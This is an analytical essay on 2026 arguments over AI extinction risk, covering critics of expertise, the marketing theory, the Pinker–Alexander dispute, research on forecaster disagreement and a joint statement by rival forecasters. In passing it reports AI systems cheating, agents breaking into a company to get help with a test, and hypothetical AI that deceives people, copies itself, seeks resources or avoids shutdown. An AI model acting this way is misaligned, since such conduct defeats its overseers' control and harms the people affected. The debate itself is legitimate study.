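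Bender made a similar complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said that journalists believe people in the industry, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wanted many more kinds of expertise, to counter technology companies' growing power.

A chain of probabilities shows why she has a point. For AI to kill everyone, companies would have to build a sufficiently powerful system, people would have to lose control of it, it would have to act in ways that threaten humanity, and it would have to overcome every attempt to survive. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 41%. At 50% a step it is 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. Coxon's work gave him some knowledge of the first two steps, but the last depends on biology, warfare and the resilience of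 power grids and food supplies.

Willison quoted a critic who made this objection forcefully. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would work, and he is not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. The critic argued that the public can't be expected to know these subjects, so the burden of proof is on those making the claims.

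In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee, pointing out that he had spent about three years at the two companies. Marcus considered him a good witness to what his colleagues believed and how they justified carrying on, but a poor authority on whether humanity would survive. A newspaper could report his testimony as news without presenting his forecast as an expert finding.

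Michael Vermeer, who works on the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, examined with colleagues how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule out any of the three, but found that each would require human action and face serious obstacles. Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. The need for human action is only partly reassuring, because an AI could pay people or deceive them into helping.

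Bender's demand for wider expertise should also apply to critics. A linguist can explain why people see a mind in a chatbot, but that explanation can't be used to predict how good next year's models will be at hacking. When Bender and Hanna discussed *AI 2027* on their podcast, Bender went through its creators' credentials and pointed out that Kokotajlo had made *Time*'s AI list, not its main one. She then read out that his earlier predictions had held up well, which is a better qualification for a forecaster than a place on either list, and moved on with a joke about "super predictor dudes".

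Several critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is already happening. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, told Prospect's readers that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology in front of us. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru made a similar argument on CNN about discrimination by algorithms and decisions that nobody can inspect. This may well happen, since news coverage is limited, but neither critic gave figures showing that attention to one danger had reduced action on the other. Alarm can also have the opposite effect. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, cites the summer's incidents as a reason to regulate aggressively.

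Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* scorned the probabilities that AI staff were exchanging, comparing them to the fantastical profits that young founders promise investors. But it also cautioned left-leaning critics against dismissing every warning as an attempt to scare people. That explanation fitted their existing suspicions too neatly, and developers were reporting that their systems often cheated and did things nobody intended.

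### Are warnings of extinction a form of marketing?

A common reply to people like Coxon is that AI companies encourage fear of their products because it makes the products sound powerful. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, separates three versions of this theory: companies supposedly want to advertise their models' abilities, to distract people from present harms, or to obtain regulations that would shut out smaller competitors.

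Many of the warnings about AI come from people with no AI product to sell, which suggests they aren't mainly a sales technique. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some of the best-known warnings came from people who had left the industry, and Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. LeCun does have something to sell, since he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and he says he isn't worried.

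Alexander also found a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei talked about superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worrying in public about companies racing each other and neglecting safety.

This is enough to reject the idea that companies invented the fear. It doesn't quite support Alexander's further claim that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, because he compares a survey of researchers with a list of individuals and has no matching survey of staff. Even if someone sincerely held a belief in 2013, a company might have other reasons for publicising it in 2026.

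Marcus makes a different claim, about the effects of the warnings, which most of Alexander's evidence doesn't address. He accepts that the people giving warnings are sincere, but thinks they have provided free publicity and made the leading companies richer. He says that each time they say AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more". Testing this would require comparing investment after warnings with investment at other times, which Marcus doesn't do. The comparison would be difficult because the models and the companies' revenue were also growing quickly, and either could explain the investment.

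The argument sharpened when reporters saw a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares. The draft warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times suggested that this might be "doom-bragging", or a way to draw attention away from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. The newspaper's other explanation seems more likely. A prospectus has to disclose serious risks, and leaving out one that the chief executive had described in public would have looked very strange.

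Whether the theory about regulation holds depends on the rules a company asks for. An expensive licence for every model would hurt small firms most, whereas a limit on how fast companies can develop the most advanced systems would slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Amodei's proposals in September included such a limit, so they don't fit the theory well, though the details of a law could still favour Anthropic.

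A self-interested warning can still be true. Lock makers profit when people fear burglary, but burglary is a real risk. If a company benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check the claim against other sources before accepting or rejecting it.

### Pinker and Alexander

The most thorough argument of the autumn was between Alexander and Pinker, who both consider AI dangerous. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and set out his objections. Alexander answered with another open letter, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

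Pinker objected that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that however clever it is, it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that this is all his argument needs. He argued that if later models keep improving, they will eventually pass humans even at the things AI does relatively badly. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a person, even though cruise ships are, on the grounds that objects can be big in some ways and small in others.

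He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests. That is good evidence that a model which beats its predecessor on one test will usually beat it on others. It doesn't show that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Shoe size and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren, because both increase with age. The remaining variation can also matter in practice, as it did in Epoch AI's test of real work.

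Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because an AI can't discover a drug's side effects by reasoning alone. Parts of science will therefore remain slow. But the need for experiments limits only the speed of some achievements, and mathematics and hacking require far less contact with the physical world.

Alexander also brought up Pinker's failed forecasts. According to IT之家, Pinker had already admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained agents seriously, and wants careful engineering backed by independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

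Another dispute was about what an AI would want. Pinker called most disaster scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into raw material. He thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The usual answer is that an AI might seek power without that desire, because whatever its goal, it could pursue it better with more resources and without anyone switching it off. The Hugging Face attack lends this some support, because the agents broke into a company to get help with a test. But that is far less extreme than killing everyone, and the paperclip story also requires a machine that ignores every other consideration.

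*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker notes that its authors had called 2027 their most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. This is a little misleading, because the year refers to the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030.

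Pinker then attacked Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes his description of them as "moods with decimal points". There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and nobody would survive to check a forecast that came true. Pinker is right that the numbers look more precise than they are. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and if it spends nothing, it is also relying on an unstated estimate of the risk.

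Pinker and Alexander also disagreed about AI's dependence on people. Pinker regards AI's need for people to make its chips and generate its electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand this work over to AI voluntarily. Their disagreement is about what will happen, so it could gradually be settled by evidence, such as how many factories and power stations can run without staff.

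| Subject | Pinker | Alexander | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A mechanism suited to some problems and not others | A broad ability that rises with each generation of models | Concepts |
| Motives | Disaster stories confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate | A machine can have goals its builders never intended | Concepts and facts |
| AI's dependence on people | A safeguard | People will give it up | Facts, mostly about the future |
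| Odds of extinction | Too vague to deserve a number | One in five to one in three | Facts, and the concept of probability |
| How to argue | Criticise the idea, not the person | Pinker spread insults about worried people | Conduct |

The quarrel over conduct had little to do with AI. Alexander accused Pinker of repeating or promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, paranoid or live unconventionally, and wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker "squirm" on a stage. Pinker apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had never called him names. In 2023, however, Pinker had mocked Alexander's wider circle, writing that parts of the movement "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with supercomputers. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced his words with the comment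 "He is harsh". Pinker's remark criticises a group's habits of thought, so it falls somewhere between attacking an idea and attacking people.

Robbins noticed how much Alexander and Pinker had in common. Both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it now. Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if researchers can't make them safe. Pinker has less reason to consider such a ban because he doubts that "smarter than ours" is a clear idea.

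### What researchers found about the disagreement

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's future are mostly about history and philosophy. They set aside whether the effects will be good and compare "transformationalists", who think AGI will remake society, with a more varied group of sceptics. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only probable.

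They identify three questions that knowledge of today's models can't settle: whether anything other than a living brain can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technology keeps accelerating in the long run. On the last question, the inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This may explain why Marcus sees one method levelling off in the same few years in which his opponents see the next one taking over.

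Kurzweil's reasoning has an awkward precedent in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the 1900s that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini think belief in an inevitable transformation can help bring it about, because companies and countries that expect one will race to be first.

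Their paper interprets what people have written and does not measure the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure it in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Several language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the reasons behind them, then labelled each reason as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

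The researchers next paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and asked whether one person could consistently hold both.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 9,182 | 82% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 26% |

The two sides of the argument about jobs usually made claims that could both be true. One person might say that AI will create new kinds of work, and another that it will ruin many translators. On extinction, however, the two sides contradicted each other.

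The camps rarely talked past each other over present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of AI and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They differ about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects people to develop defences as new dangers appear, including AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance after a mistake. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people could accept that a chatbot made someone less lonely and still deny that this was real companionship.

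These percentages need some caution. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so one talkative guest can affect hundreds of pairs. In 76% of cases the software had to fill in at least one unstated reason. Guests on a technology podcast may agree more than the public does about present facts, so the study is weak evidence about people who think today's AI is useless.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to resolve the disagreement about forecasts and causes through evidence and discussion, bringing together 22 people with opposing views. The worried participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI catastrophe threatening humanity's existence by 2100 at 20%. The others, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. As Koçak and colleagues note, the effort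 took months and produced little convergence.

One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point, partly because the same evidence can move both sides in the same direction. If a discovery raised the worried group's estimate from 20% to 30% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1%, the sceptics' estimate would be about eight times as high, but the gap would have grown from about 20 points to 29.

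The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics then put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon disaster might come and what kind it would be. With only 22 participants, the exact figures could easily have differed with another group.

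### Markets and insiders

The writer Richard Hanania offers a simpler explanation, that the camps trust different sources. He writes that people who, like him, see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. He was answering a critic who had accused him of ignoring the rapid growth in measures such as METR's.

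Markets have the advantage that people who are wrong lose money. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect catastrophe by asking, "why don't you short the market?" (quoted in Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*). Shorting a share means betting that its price will fall. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and a company's shares may soar until shortly before the disaster. The absence of such bets is therefore weak evidence that people don't believe in the danger.

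Interest rates are a better test, and Shapira, who expects catastrophe, concedes the point to Cowen. Someone who thinks the world may end soon has less reason to save, so they should demand more interest before lending. If lenders thought there was a 20% chance of losing everything within ten years, they would need about 2.3 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even on average. If long-term rates haven't risen by nearly that much, most lenders don't expect the end of the world. But they may not have thought about it, and very few have seen an unreleased model.

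Insiders have seen those models, but they are not a random sample of informed people. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 believe superintelligence is near. If half of the believers and 5% of the others join an AI company, it will have 50 believers and 45 doubters. Most of its staff will believe superintelligence is near, even though nobody has learned anything new there. Insiders' reports of what they have seen are therefore more valuable than the number of insiders who share an opinion.

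Hanania's contrast doesn't match the division between sceptics and believers very well. Newton, who takes the dangers seriously, relied on investors' judgement to show that AI was real. Zitron thinks investors have been fooled, and he doesn't trust the companies either.

### What the rival forecasters agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the *AI 2027* authors in the magazine Asterisk. The statement depends on a distinction between the AI of the time and "strong AGI", a hypothetical system that would be far more broadly capable and dependable. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future.

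They also agreed that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. That prediction describes 2026 well. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and accepted that strong AGI might not arrive that decade.

The signatories wrote that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open about their work and submit to audits, and governments to employ people who could follow what was happening. They thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good. They all opposed a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company would use AI to build ever better AI without the public knowing.

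Narayanan and Kapoor conceded less than it may seem by agreeing that alignment was unsolved, because they don't think control depends on it. *AI 2027* argues that control without alignment would fail once AI was far more capable than the people supervising it. The statement did not resolve that disagreement or the question of how soon strong AGI might come. But both sides could still support audits and public reporting, because both would see a problem if an auditor found a system breaking out of its test environment.
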